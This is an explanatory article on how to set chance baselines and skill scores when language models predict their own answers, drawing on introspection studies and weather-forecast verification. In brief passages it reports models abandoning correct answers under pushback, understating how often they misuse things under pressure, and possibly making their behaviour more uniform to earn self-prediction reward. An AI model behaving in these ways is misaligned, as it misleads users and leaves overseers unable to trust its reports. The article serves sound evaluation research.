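# Baselines for self-prediction accuracy: what counts as better than chance when a model predicts its own answers

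## What is self-prediction accuracy, and why does the raw number say so little?

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A user can ask a model how it would reply to some other prompt. Its answer, given without running that other prompt, is a self-prediction. Self-prediction accuracy is the share of these predictions that match what the model outputs when given those prompts.

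Researchers measure self-prediction accuracy because most of what a model says about itself can't be checked against a known answer. Nobody knows how to check a chatbot's statement that it is content, but an experimenter can check its prediction that its next number would be even by running the prompt. Researchers hope that accuracy on checkable questions tells us something about how far to trust a model on the rest. Whether a given percentage supports that hope depends on its baseline, the score that a predictor with no self-knowledge would have reached on the same questions.

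### One item, step by step

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version of the task that much of the later work builds on or disputes. In one example, a model has to complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the", and it outputs "Kingdom of Nejd". This output is the actual behaviour. The experimenters set the model to give its most likely output, so that each prompt has one answer to check against. They then extract a simple feature of the output, called a behaviour property. Here it is the second character, "i".

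The experimenters then ask the same model, in a separate conversation that doesn't include the first, what the second character of its output would be if it had been asked to complete "Early in 1931, the". A reply of "i" counts as correct. They repeat this over many prompts and properties and calculate the percentage of correct replies.

The test asks for the second character because a model asked "what would your output be?" could ignore the wording around the sentence, complete it as usual, and get full marks for ordinary text completion. The letter "i" is not a natural continuation of "Early in 1931, the", so to produce it reliably, the model has to work out its likely completion and then find the second character, without writing the completion down. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asks for the k-th word of a model's own reply, with k between 1 and 10, and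 forbids written-out reasoning because the model could otherwise write out its reply and read off the word.

Other properties in use include whether a number is even, whether a reply starts with a vowel, and whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. Asking about a property instead of the output itself stops a model from passing by plain text completion, but it also tends to make the right answer easier to guess, because it reduces many possible outputs to a few possible answers. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Always guessing "cat" would be right 60% of the time, while always guessing "a" as the second letter would be right 70% of the time.

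A low raw score can also come from refusals or wrongly formatted answers rather than wrong predictions. In that study, models without special training gave such replies to about half of the hypothetical questions, and the scoring counted each one as an error.

### What a fixed guess scores

Suppose a model that continues number sequences gives an even number 80% of the time. This is the base rate of "even" for this model on this type of question. Someone who predicts "even" for every sequence, without reading any of them, will be right about 80% of the time. A reader who takes chance to be 50%, as in a coin toss (uniform chance, or 1/k for k possible answers), would see a 30-point advantage and mistake it for insight into particular sequences. The accuracy of this fixed guess is the most-common-answer baseline. Binder and colleagues, who use this example, count self-prediction that does not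 beat it as a failure.

Raw accuracy becomes less informative as one answer becomes more common. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ask models whether a given edit to a prompt would change their answer. If edits change a model's answer in 5% of cases, a predictor that always replies "no" scores 95%.

One item from the experiment shows how little a single correct "no" can mean. Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs two pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The edited prompt adds a remark that the dataset records Alex's weight as 497, one pound less than the arithmetic gives. Over ten runs of the edited prompt, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 nine times, Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times and Claude Opus 4.7 three times. When asked separately whether the edit would change the answer, all three said no and gave nearly the same explanation,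 that they would use the stated relationship and ignore the remark. The experimenters treat the result of the majority of runs as the truth, so Claude's "no" is correct and the other two are wrong. The scores differ only because the models behaved differently on the edited prompt, since their predictions were nearly the same.

Raw accuracy can rank an uninformed predictor above an informed one. Suppose 50 of a thousand edits change the answer, and a predictor correctly flags 30 of them but also flags 60 of the other 950. A third of the edits it flags do change the answer, compared with one in twenty of all edits, so it has some information about individual edits. Yet its accuracy is 92%, lower than the 95% scored by a predictor that always answers "no change".

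Raw scores also can't be used to rank models, because each model is scored against its own behaviour and the correct answers therefore differ between models. A model that scores 70% when edits change half of its answers is twenty points above its best fixed guess, while a model that scores 95% when edits change 5% of its answers only matches its best fixed guess. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues also report skill, which is the model's score minus the score of a predictor that uses only the overall distribution of answers. On their suite of nine tasks (some scored by accuracy, others by closeness to a measured value or similar measures), the small open model Qwen3-8B scores 0.702 out of 1 and has a skill of +0.108. The best of the 18 models on their leaderboard has a skill of +0.147.

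Comparing a model with the most-common-answer baseline is a little harsh, because the experimenter chooses the fixed guess after seeing the answers. A model that could report "about four in five of my numbers are even" would know something real about itself, but it would get no credit for that in this comparison. In practice, models often don't know even their own base rates. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do various things, many of them undesirable, and then measured the rates. The stated rates were 0.19 too low on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time in every exam subject tested, but it sometimes did.

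### Three claims that need different baselines

People cite self-prediction scores in support of claims of quite different strength, and it's easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that the predictions carry information about particular questions, meaning that they change from prompt to prompt and tend to change in the right direction. The most-common-answer baseline is the natural comparison for this claim because it makes the same guess every time. Beating this baseline shows very little about where the information came from. Zeng and colleagues state that a model may get a report right by using its internals, by picking up hints in the wording of the prompt, or by knowing what language models are generally like, and that their benchmark does not separate these sources.

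A stronger claim is that the predictions contain information that can't be inferred from the question's text. Someone who has never used the model would still predict that it will continue "2, 4, 6, 8" with an even number. If the test has enough items like this, that person will comfortably beat the 80% guess just by reading the prompts. Testing the claim therefore requires a question-only baseline, which is a predictor given the prompt but no access to the model's internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require that any test of introspection not be solvable from cues in the input. They re-examined a related type of experiment, in which models predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models or better, so the models' success did not show that they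 had used anything internal.

The claim that usually draws attention is that a model's predictions carry information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Such information is called privileged access. Beating a simple question-only classifier doesn't establish it, because the model may just be better at reading the questions, or may have learned from its training text how chatbots generally reply. The experimenter therefore needs a capable outside predictor, typically a second language model, preferably trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. One model predicting another is called cross-prediction, and one form of self-advantage is the amount by which a model predicts itself better than other models predict it.

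Whether current models have such an advantage is in dispute. Binder and colleagues reported one in models trained for the task. Naphade and colleagues found that models without such training also predicted themselves better, on average, than their peers predicted them (p = 0.021). Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by their correlation with measured behaviour across situations, and asking a model about itself seemed to add almost nothing. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at +0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it at +0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves correlated with the target model's behaviour at +0.35.

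Even if a self-prediction advantage holds up, it may not show introspection. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another group's finding that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. A model is most similar to itself, so some self-advantage is to be expected from similarity alone. Singh and colleagues add that even established privileged access would fall short of introspection in their strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as such. They point out that every computation in a language model runs on its internal states, yet nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it classifies the sentiment of a review.

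### What people want self-reports for

Nobody needs a model to predict the second character of its own answer, since one could just run the prompt, as Binder and colleagues concede. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) concede the same about their task in *Would this change your answer?*, where they train models to predict the effects of prompt edits. Self-prediction is of interest when running the prompt is impractical or would not answer the question, and these cases do not all depend on the same claim.

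Developers want to forecast how a model will behave in long interactions with tools and several parties, which are expensive to stage and hard to measure. An accurate forecast is useful whatever its source. But if a question about AI agents in general predicts the behaviour equally well, asking the model about itself has no advantage.

Self-prediction has to meet a higher standard when it is used to study a model's honesty or dispositions. Binder and colleagues hope that a model could report how confident it is in an answer, or reveal unintended goals that its developers could not easily infer from the training data. If an outsider with the same evidence could have made the same report, the developers could have learned what it says without the model's help.

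Inner states are the hardest case. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, note that we rely heavily on what people tell us to find out whether they are in pain, and ask whether self-reports could ever serve the same purpose for AI systems. They call the self-reports of language models at the time spurious, because a model trained on human writing will produce human-sounding reports of pain whatever is going on inside it.

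Developers have begun to collect such reports anyway. Anthropic published a model welfare assessment in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* that the company relies extensively on self-reports in this work. In a later assessment, which Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Opus 5*, the model called its reports unreliable 97% of the time, on the grounds that it cannot introspect.

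Perez and Long propose training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, in the hope that what the models learn carries over to questions that don't, such as those about inner states. Self-prediction items are an obvious source of training questions. But if always answering "no" already scores 95% on them, training may teach the model little more than to answer "no", which wouldn't help it answer questions about its inner states.

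## How should the chance level be set when some answers are much more common than others?

At least three figures are used as "chance" in self-prediction tests, and they are equal only when every answer is equally common. Suppose a behaviour property has k possible answers and the model gives them in shares p₁, p₂, …, pₖ. Someone predicting the model's answers without reading the questions could guess in three obvious ways.

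| Way of guessing | Expected accuracy | With shares of 70%, 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly among the k answers (uniform chance) | 1/k | 33% |
| In proportion to the shares | p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ² | 54% |
| Always the most common answer | the largest p | 70% |

If a model gives three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, a proportional guesser picks the most common answer 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, which contributes 0.49 to its accuracy. The other two answers add 0.04 and 0.01, for a total of 0.54. An even guesser, which picks each answer equally often, is right a third of the time regardless of how common each answer is.

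Always naming the most common answer scores at least as well as guessing in proportion to the shares, which scores at least as well as guessing evenly. Anyone who ignores the questions names each answer with some fixed frequency, so their expected accuracy is the average of the shares, weighted by those frequencies. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no one guessing this way can beat always naming the most common answer. Proportional guessing beats even guessing because it moves guesses from rare answers to common ones. Its advantage is the sum of the squared differences between each share and 1/k, where k is the number of possible answers. This sum is zero only if the shares are equal.

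A model that predicts its own answers on this property with 60% accuracy is 27 points above uniform chance, 6 points above proportional guessing and 10 points below the most-common-answer baseline. A predictor that ignores the questions, names the most common answer 82% of the time and splits its remaining guesses evenly among the other answers would also score 60% on average. So the score gives no reason to think that the model's predictions depend on the question.

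A model can also reach 60% accuracy with predictions that clearly carry some information about when it gives the rarer answers. On a hundred items, it might correctly predict 39 of the 70 common answers, 14 of the 20 less common ones and 7 of the 10 rare ones. Accuracy can't distinguish this model from one that gets 60 right without such information, though scores such as Cohen's kappa and balanced accuracy can help.

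### Why the most common answer is the usual choice

Weather forecasters have dealt with the same problem for decades. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, define skill as improvement over an optimal naive prediction, which they show depends on the base rate and on the loss, meaning how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Accuracy weights all errors equally, so the best naive prediction is the most common answer.

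The best fixed guess can change when one kind of error is worse than another. Suppose that 5% of prompt edits change a model's answer, and that a developer considers a missed change 30 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 point, then over a hundred edits, always saying "no change" gives a penalty of 5 × 30 = 150 points, and always saying "change" gives 95. The better fixed guess is therefore "change", even though it is the rarer answer. When the model has to state a rate and is scored by squared error, the best fixed guess is the average rate, which is the baseline Zeng and colleagues use for such tasks.

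Another weakness of uniform chance is that it depends on how the experimenter counts the possible answers. If two answers that the model never gives are added to the 70/20/10 list, 1/k falls from 33% to 20%, but the other two figures don't change. For a property such as the second character of a reply, it isn't clear whether k should be 26 or should also include digits, spaces and punctuation.

Even with a fixed list of k answers, 1/k can be far too low a baseline if more than one answer counts as right. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the model has to say which of three edits is most likely to change its answer. By default they run each prompt once, so two or three edits can tie, and they accept any of the tied edits as correct. If, on 60% of the items, none of the edits changed the answer, every reply to those items would count as correct, and guessing evenly among the three edits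 would score 73% instead of 33%. In one of their checks, six frontier models averaged 0.922 on this task, which looks close to perfect if chance is taken to be one in three. The score should be compared with the best fixed guess under the same lenient scoring, which is how Zeng and colleagues calculate their baseline.

Zeng and colleagues use a more lenient baseline for free-text answers. They set it at zero for two tasks, in which a model predicts its full output or writes an edit that would change its answer, so skill equals the raw score. Zero seems too low for both, because some of the outputs are multiple-choice answers, which a fixed guess would sometimes get right, and a single stock edit would presumably change at least some answers. Zeng and colleagues note that these two tasks add a lot to the average skill, so their best model's average of +0.147 is probably due in part to successes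 that a fixed guess or edit would also have produced.

*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for all three kinds of guessing on Russian SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests with a public leaderboard. The tests don't involve self-prediction, but the chance levels are calculated the same way. On a task with three possible answers, random guessing scored 0.347, proportional guessing scored 0.374, and always giving the most common answer scored 0.484. The best system on the leaderboard scored 0.546, about 0.20 above random guessing and 0.06 above always giving the most common answer.

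On another task, working out what a pronoun refers to, always answering "false" scored 0.669. Several quite different language models shared the top of the leaderboard with exactly that score, and Iazykova and colleagues conclude that they were giving the same answer to every item. Three other models, which apparently did attempt the task, scored 0.545, 0.636 and 0.649, which is better than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss but worse than always answering "false".

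Random baselines can also mislead because a random guesser's score depends on the draw. On the pronoun task, the proportional guesser scored 0.597, although its expected score was about 0.51 given the weights that Iazykova and colleagues used. On a yes/no task with almost evenly split answers, it scored 0.520 and beat the 0.503 from always giving the most common answer, which it can't do on average. The expected score takes one line to calculate, so there's little reason to simulate it.

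### One baseline for all questions, or one for each type?

Self-prediction tests usually mix several types of question. Suppose half of the questions are about whether the model's code will contain a loop, and the true answer is "yes" 90% of the time. The other half are about whether the model will refuse a request, and the true answer is "no" 90% of the time. Over the whole test, "yes" and "no" are equally common. The baseline from always guessing the most common answer is therefore 50% if the experimenter pools all the questions, and 90% if they choose a fixed guess for each type. A model that scores 85% is well above the pooled baseline but below the per-type one.

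This model can distinguish questions about loops from questions about refusals and roughly predict the usual answer to each. Under the pooled baseline, all the accuracy it gains this way counts as better than chance. But that accuracy doesn't show that it can predict which particular programs will contain a loop, and someone who had never used the model could have guessed that code tends to contain loops and that most requests don't end in a refusal.

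Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, use a thought experiment to show how far pooling can inflate a score. They imagine an ocean planet with two small islands, where no forecast can do better than each island's long-run odds. The daily temperature varies randomly around an average of α on one island and −α on the other. The forecaster has to say whether the temperature will be above zero, using further random draws from the same island's distribution. These draws have no connection to that day's weather, so the forecasts' skill ought to be zero.

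Three standard skill scores, calculated over both islands together, rose steadily as the islands' average temperatures moved apart, and the forecasts looked nearly perfect when the averages were very far apart. If one island's average is 1.28 standard deviations above zero and the other's is 1.28 below, the temperature is above zero on 90% of days on the first island and 10% on the second, the same split as with loops and refusals. A random draw from the right island's distribution then correctly predicts whether the temperature is above zero on 82% of days, compared with a pooled baseline of 50%. Scoring each island separately and averaging the results brings the skill back to zero, apart from sampling error.

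The effect was also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of January and February forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day at points across the United States. They used a common score that runs from 0 for random forecasts to 1 for perfect ones. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all the places, but the average was about 0.28 when they sorted the places into six groups by how often it rains that much.

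Zeng and colleagues use a pooled baseline, at least as their appendix defines it. For each yes/no task, it is the best single answer over all the items, which come from four sources (maths, coding, safety and social bias) and involve 17 different edits. One edit tells the model to refuse if there is any way someone could misuse its answer, and another asks only for at least one print statement in a piece of code. A model could show positive skill just by knowing which kinds of edit tend to work on it. Zeng and colleagues interpret positive skill as a sign that the model has information about particular examples. A separate baseline for each kind of edit would test that more strictly.

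Dividing the questions into smaller groups can't lower the baseline if the experimenter picks each group's most common answer from the test answers themselves. Each smaller group could keep the larger group's guess, and in some groups another guess will do better. With one question per group, the most common answer in each group is the right answer, so the baseline is 100% and no model can beat it. It therefore makes sense to divide the questions only up to a point, which depends on how much of the rise in the baseline is due to luck.

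### Luck in the most common answer

Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often in the long run. In a sample of 25 items, one answer must be more common than the other, and the split will often be 14 to 11 or 15 to 10. An experimenter who finds the more common answer and then uses it as the prediction for each of the same 25 items will always score above 50%, and will score 58% on average.

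| Items in the group | Expected baseline when the true split is 50/50 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 400 | 52% |

The excess over 50% is roughly 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. With three equally common answers and 25 items, the expected baseline is about 43% instead of 33%. The excess almost disappears when one answer dominates. If the true split is 90/10, the same answer will be the most common in virtually every sample of 25, and its average share will be 90%.

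Because the bias raises the baseline, it makes models look worse than they are. Hamill and Juras give the same warning about weather forecasts, where a small sample makes the reference forecast look too good. The bias also affects some models more than others. Zeng and colleagues calculate each baseline from the same answers they test it on, with about 100 items in each of five runs. On a yes/no task, this lowers the measured skill of a model whose answers split evenly by about four points, but barely changes it for a model whose answers split 95/5. Averaging the five runs doesn't reduce the bias, because each baseline is too high by the same expected amount. Choosing one fixed guess for all 500 items would cut the bias to under two points.

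The bias would be much worse in small groups. In one of the runs, the coding questions are grouped by kind of edit, with only three to eight items per group. If the two answers were equally likely, a separate baseline for each group would be between 64% and 75% on average.

Researchers can avoid inflating the baseline by finding the most common answer in one set of data and scoring it on another. Chance variation in the test sample then doesn't affect which answer is chosen. If the true split is 50/50, the baseline will be 50% on average, whatever the size of the samples.

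Using separate data to choose the most common answer can set the baseline too low. Suppose the true split is 60/40. With 25 separate items, the experimenter will pick the less common answer about 15% of the time, so the expected baseline is 57%. Choosing the answer from 25 test items gives 62% on average. The true figure of 60% lies between these two averages. If a model beats both baselines, or neither, the choice between them doesn't matter much.

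The most common answer should be chosen from the separate data, but its percentage has to be measured on the test items, because the shares may differ between the two sets. In the pronoun task that Iazykova and colleagues examined, "false" was the right answer for 51% of the training items and 67% of the test items. With a baseline of 51%, a model that always says "false" would have appeared to beat chance by 16 points. On the yes/no task mentioned earlier, using the share from the separate data would have set the baseline too high. About 57% of the training and validation answers were "true", but always answering "true" scored only 0.503 on the test.

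The separate data should also come from the same kind of question. One Russian SuperGLUE dataset has no training items, so Iazykova and colleagues used the answer shares from a similar dataset instead. "Entailment" made up 51% of the answers in that dataset but 42% in the one they were testing, so a fixed guess of the more common answer in the first would be the less common answer in the second.

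If there are too few items to set some aside, Hamill and Juras suggest cross-validation. The experimenter might divide the items into five parts, choose the most common answer in four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored. Leaving out one item at a time is risky when the answers are close to evenly split. With 13 "yes" and 13 "no" answers, removing any item leaves its answer in the minority, so the fixed guess is wrong every time and the baseline is 0%.

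### Where to stop dividing

Using separate data also solves most of the problem of how finely to group items. When the experimenter chooses the fixed guesses on one set of items and scores them on another, dividing too finely lowers the baseline instead of pushing it towards 100%. Suppose the true split is 60/40 in every group, so that dividing gains nothing. If the first set has only three items per group, the experimenter will pick the less common answer in about a third of the groups, and the expected baseline will drop from 60% to 53%.

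A workable rule is therefore to divide the questions by features that the experimenters set when they wrote the test, such as the property to predict, the source of the prompts or the kind of edit. A division should stay only if it makes fixed guesses, chosen on separate data, more accurate on new items. In the example of loops and refusals, dividing raises the baseline from 50% to 90% on new items, so the division stays. In the rain forecasts, using more than six groups made no appreciable difference, and Hamill and Juras stopped there.

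The first half of the rule matters because some features predict the answer very well but belong to the individual question. For example, if number sequences containing only even numbers had their own group, the fixed guess for that group would be very accurate. But forming such a group requires reading the prompts, so the result is a question-only baseline, which bears on a stronger claim. The line between a question type and a feature of the question is partly a matter of judgement, so it is worth publishing both the pooled and the per-type figures and saying what the types were.

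The experimenter also has to combine the groups in the same way for the baseline as for the model. For example, edits might change the answer 10% of the time in a group of 30 items and 60% of the time in a group of 5. Always guessing "no change" is then right on 29 of the 35 items, or 83%, but it scores only (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65% if each group counts equally. Subtracting 83% from a model score that weights the groups equally would therefore understate the model's advantage over the baseline by 18 points. Zeng and colleagues do weight groups equally, so a group of 3 coding items counts as much as a group of 31 social-bias items. To catch mistakes of this kind, Hamill and Juras recommend running a no-skill forecast through the whole calculation and checking whether it scores zero.

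### One model, one checkpoint

Each model is scored against its own behaviour, so each needs its own baseline. A baseline also applies to only one checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training. If one model predicts another, the baseline should come from the model being predicted.

The chance level should be recalculated after fine-tuning, because training can change how often a model gives each answer. Suppose a model continues number sequences with an even number 60% of the time and correctly predicts whether its answer will be even 63% of the time. After training on self-prediction, its accuracy rises to 88%, but it now gives an even number 90% of the time. Its accuracy has gone from three points above what it would get by always guessing "even" to two points below. Measured against the old baseline of 60%, the model would seem to have gained a lot of self-knowledge,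 when its answers had only become more predictable.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that the training changed that behaviour. A tuned model's predictions therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training, and they might fit its old answers better than its new ones. An experimenter who scores the predictions against the old answers won't notice the difference.

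For most tasks, Zeng and colleagues record the correct answers for training once, from the model as it was before training, because rerunning all the prompts after every update would take too much compute. They argue that their training method changes the model only slightly, and they found no significant difference in the results when they refreshed the answers periodically. For the evaluation, they measure the trained model's behaviour and calculate the baseline from that. Reusing old answers seems reasonable for producing training examples, but it would be a poor way to produce a baseline, since even a small shift in how often the model gives each answer could be as large as the margins over the baseline.

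If the answers are refreshed during training, a model rewarded for predicting its current behaviour could, in principle, earn more reward by making that behaviour more uniform. This would raise both its accuracy and its baseline, which is another reason to recalculate the baseline at the end.

The experimenter should also measure the answer shares under the same settings as the behaviour that predictions are scored against. The same checkpoint may behave differently with another system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), with written-out reasoning switched on, or at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. The settings used aren't always the ones the experimenter requested. Zeng and colleagues requested a temperature of 0 throughout, but some providers' systems override this and use 1 when reasoning is on.

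### Is the comparison fair to the model?

People disagree about whether a model should be marked down for scoring below a fixed guess of its own most common answer. The case against this baseline is that it uses the hindsight mentioned earlier, since the experimenter picks the guess from a count of the answers that the model has never seen. If the model scores 75% and the fixed guess scores 80%, most of that 80% comes from the experimenter's records, so it seems odd to call it the score of a predictor with no information.

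One objection is that the model shouldn't need to see the records, because the habits in them are its own. If it nearly always gives even numbers, it could use that fact to predict "even" every time and match the baseline. On this view, the baseline is the score that the crudest self-knowledge would achieve, and a model that scores lower either lacks that knowledge or fails to use it. Knowledge of one's general habits may also be valuable in itself. A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online discussion of Binder and colleagues' work, argues roughly that if a model's statements are informative about whether it has, say, a wealth-seeking policy, then working out answers from that policy might lead to something we would want to call introspection.

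The evidence suggests that current models mostly can't supply their own base rates. Zeng and colleagues gave the models a standing instruction to think about their "own tendencies, biases, and typical approach" and not about what the correct answer should be. When they dropped this instruction for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, its skill barely changed.

In another of their examples, Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how often its solution to a programming problem would call any of a list of built-in functions. It estimated 92%, explaining that max() was the most common choice for such a problem, but it used one of the functions in only one of five attempts. The explanation sensibly describes how people write this sort of program but gives little information about how this model writes it.

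Blandfort and Pawar measured the largest understatement for misuse under pressure. The models denied such misuse in almost every situation, and their stated rates were 0.42 too low on average.

Denials like these also make a tie with the baseline hard to interpret. If a model abandons a correct answer under pushback in 10% of cases and always predicts that it won't, its accuracy is 90%, which equals the most-common-answer baseline. Its prediction may reflect knowledge of its own behavior, or it may only reflect how a well-behaved assistant should act, in which case the model would predict the same thing even if it abandoned correct answers half the time. One way to find out is to ask the model which answer it gives most often and score that as a fixed guess. If a model gives even numbers 80% of the time but answers that most of its numbers are odd, its fixed guess scores 20%. The other 60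 points of the baseline come from the experimenter having seen the model's answers. The model's question-by-question predictions can then be compared with both figures.

Another remedy is to show the model its own base rates. Blandfort and Pawar did something close to this when they showed models their measured rates in other situations before asking about a new one. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from +0.04 to +0.19. This increase doesn't show whether the models had learned their overall rates, because correlation only measures whether predictions rise and fall with behaviour. A constant prediction scores zero in their study even if it is exactly right on average. This avoids rewarding blanket denials, but it also gives no credit for predicting the base rate correctly. If the study had measured accuracy instead, a baseline using the measured rates would have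 been a fair comparison, because the models had seen those rates too.

The complaint is even weaker for models trained on examples of their own behaviour. The examples contain the base rate, and always predicting the most common answer is about the easiest thing to learn from them. If a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% in training and the baseline is 80%, the model may have learned only which answer it gives most often.

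For models without such training, how fair the baseline is depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. If the claim is only that the predictions carry information about particular questions, it doesn't matter how the experimenter chose the fixed guess or whether the model had the same resources. But failing to reach the baseline doesn't show that a model knows nothing about itself. The model with 60% accuracy on the 70/20/10 property might have predicted most of its rare answers correctly, and a fixed guess would have missed all of them.

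## Which scores correct for uneven answers, and when do they disagree?

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day he forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
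|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |

Finley judged his forecasts by the share that were correct, 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time and required no study of the weather. It would have resulted in 51 mistakes, compared with Finley's 95.

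Finley's forecasts still contained information. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts but only 0.9% of the others. Gilbert and two other critics soon proposed scores that credited this, each accounting for luck differently.

Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 tornado forecasts made at random would be correct about 1.8 times. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from Finley's 28 hits. He also subtracted them from the 123 occasions with a tornado, a tornado forecast or both. Dividing the first result by the second gives 0.22. The 2,680 easy cases, with no tornado and no tornado forecast, hardly affect this score.

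The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of Finley's forecasts and a random guesser the rest, and he calculated the infallible forecaster's share. Random guessing adds equally to the hit rate (the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast) and the false-alarm rate (the share of tornado-free occasions for which he forecast one), while infallible forecasts add only to the hit rate. The infallible share is therefore the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 54.9% minus 2.6%, or 0.52.

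In 1885 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a score equal to the squared correlation between forecast and outcome, which gives 0.14. In 1888 he worked out a second score, which corrects the share of correct forecasts for chance and gives 0.36. He didn't recommend it. He thought the real mistake was to average success on two such different kinds of forecast, and wrote that removing chance from the result "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Heidke published the formula for the second score in 1926, and forecasters now call it the Heidke skill score. Outside meteorology it is better known as Cohen's kappa.

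### A thousand prompt edits

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompt edits change a model's answer. The model predicts a change for 100 of the edits and is right about 30 of them. (This is the earlier example of a thousand edits, with ten more false alarms.)

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "change" | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Model predicts "no change" | 20 | 880 | 900 |

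The model's accuracy, a, is 91%. Always predicting "no change" scores 95%, which is the most-common-answer baseline, b. The hit rate, H, is 60% (30 of the 50 edits that change the answer), and the false-alarm rate, F, is 7.4% (70 of the 950 edits that don't). The share of edits that change the answer, p, is 5%, and the share for which the model predicts a change, q, is 10%. The formulas below also use e, the expected accuracy of someone who predicts "change" at random but as often as the model does.

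| Score | Formula | Always "no change" | This model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill as a difference | a − b | 0 | −0.04 |
| Skill as a ratio | (a − b) / (1 − b) | 0 | −0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | (a − e) / (1 − e) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Balanced accuracy | (H + 1 − F) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Peirce's score | H − F | 0 | 0.53 |
| Matthews correlation | (H − F) × √[p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)] | 0/0, usually set to 0 | 0.38 |

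Always predicting "change" gets the same result as always predicting "no change" on the last four scores, but does far worse on the first two (−0.90 and −18).

Skill as a ratio and kappa are easiest to understand by counting mistakes. The model makes 90 mistakes. Always predicting "no change" makes 50, so the model makes 80% more and its skill is −0.80. Predicting "change" for 100 edits chosen at random would make 140 mistakes on average, so the model makes 36% fewer and its kappa is 0.36. The two scores have opposite signs because they compare the model with different baselines.

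People often confuse kappa's guesser with the proportional guesser from the previous section. For example, *Automatic Detection of Microsleep Episodes With Deep Learning* describes kappa as a comparison with random answers that follow the proportions in the data. A guesser like that would predict "change" for 5% of the edits and be right 90.5% of the time. Measured against it, the model's score would fall to 0.05. The guesser in kappa's formula predicts "change" for 10% of the edits, because the model does, and is right only 86% of the time. The two guessers are the same if the model predicts each answer as often as it occurs.

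Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on edits that change the answer and its accuracy on edits that don't. It equals half of Peirce's score plus 0.5, so the two contain the same information. Later researchers reinvented Peirce's score several times, so it is also called Youden's index, the true skill statistic and bookmaker informedness. The Matthews correlation is the Pearson correlation between predictions and outcomes when "change" counts as 1 and "no change" as 0. Its square is Doolittle's score of 1885.

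Kappa, Peirce's score and the Matthews correlation always agree on whether a model does better than chance. A hundred random predictions of "change" would include 5 hits on average, and the model has 30, a surplus of 25. All three scores are positive when this surplus is positive. Murphy shows that nearly all the scores of the 1880s have essentially this surplus in the numerator and differ in what they divide it by.

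Balanced accuracy and kappa also work with more than two answers. They distinguish the two predictors from the previous section, which were both right on 60 of 100 items with answers split 70/20/10. The predictor that found most of the rarer answers has a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the three answers) of 0.65 and a kappa between 0.29 and 0.38, depending on which wrong answers it gave. The predictor that ignored the questions has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.33 and an expected kappa of about zero.

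### Why an informed model can lose to a constant guess

The model's predictions of "change" are right 30% of the time, and its predictions of "no change" are wrong 2.2% of the time. So an edit is about 13 times as likely to change the answer when the model predicts that it will. Yet the model is less accurate than it would be if it always predicted "no change". It predicted "change" for 100 edits, which gained it 30 correct predictions and lost it 70, and this accounts for the 4-point deficit.

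Predicting the rarer answer raises accuracy only if that prediction is right more than half the time. When edits rarely change the answer, a model can have a lot of information about which edits matter without any edit being more than 50% likely to change it. The model would then get the highest accuracy by always predicting "no change", without using that information.

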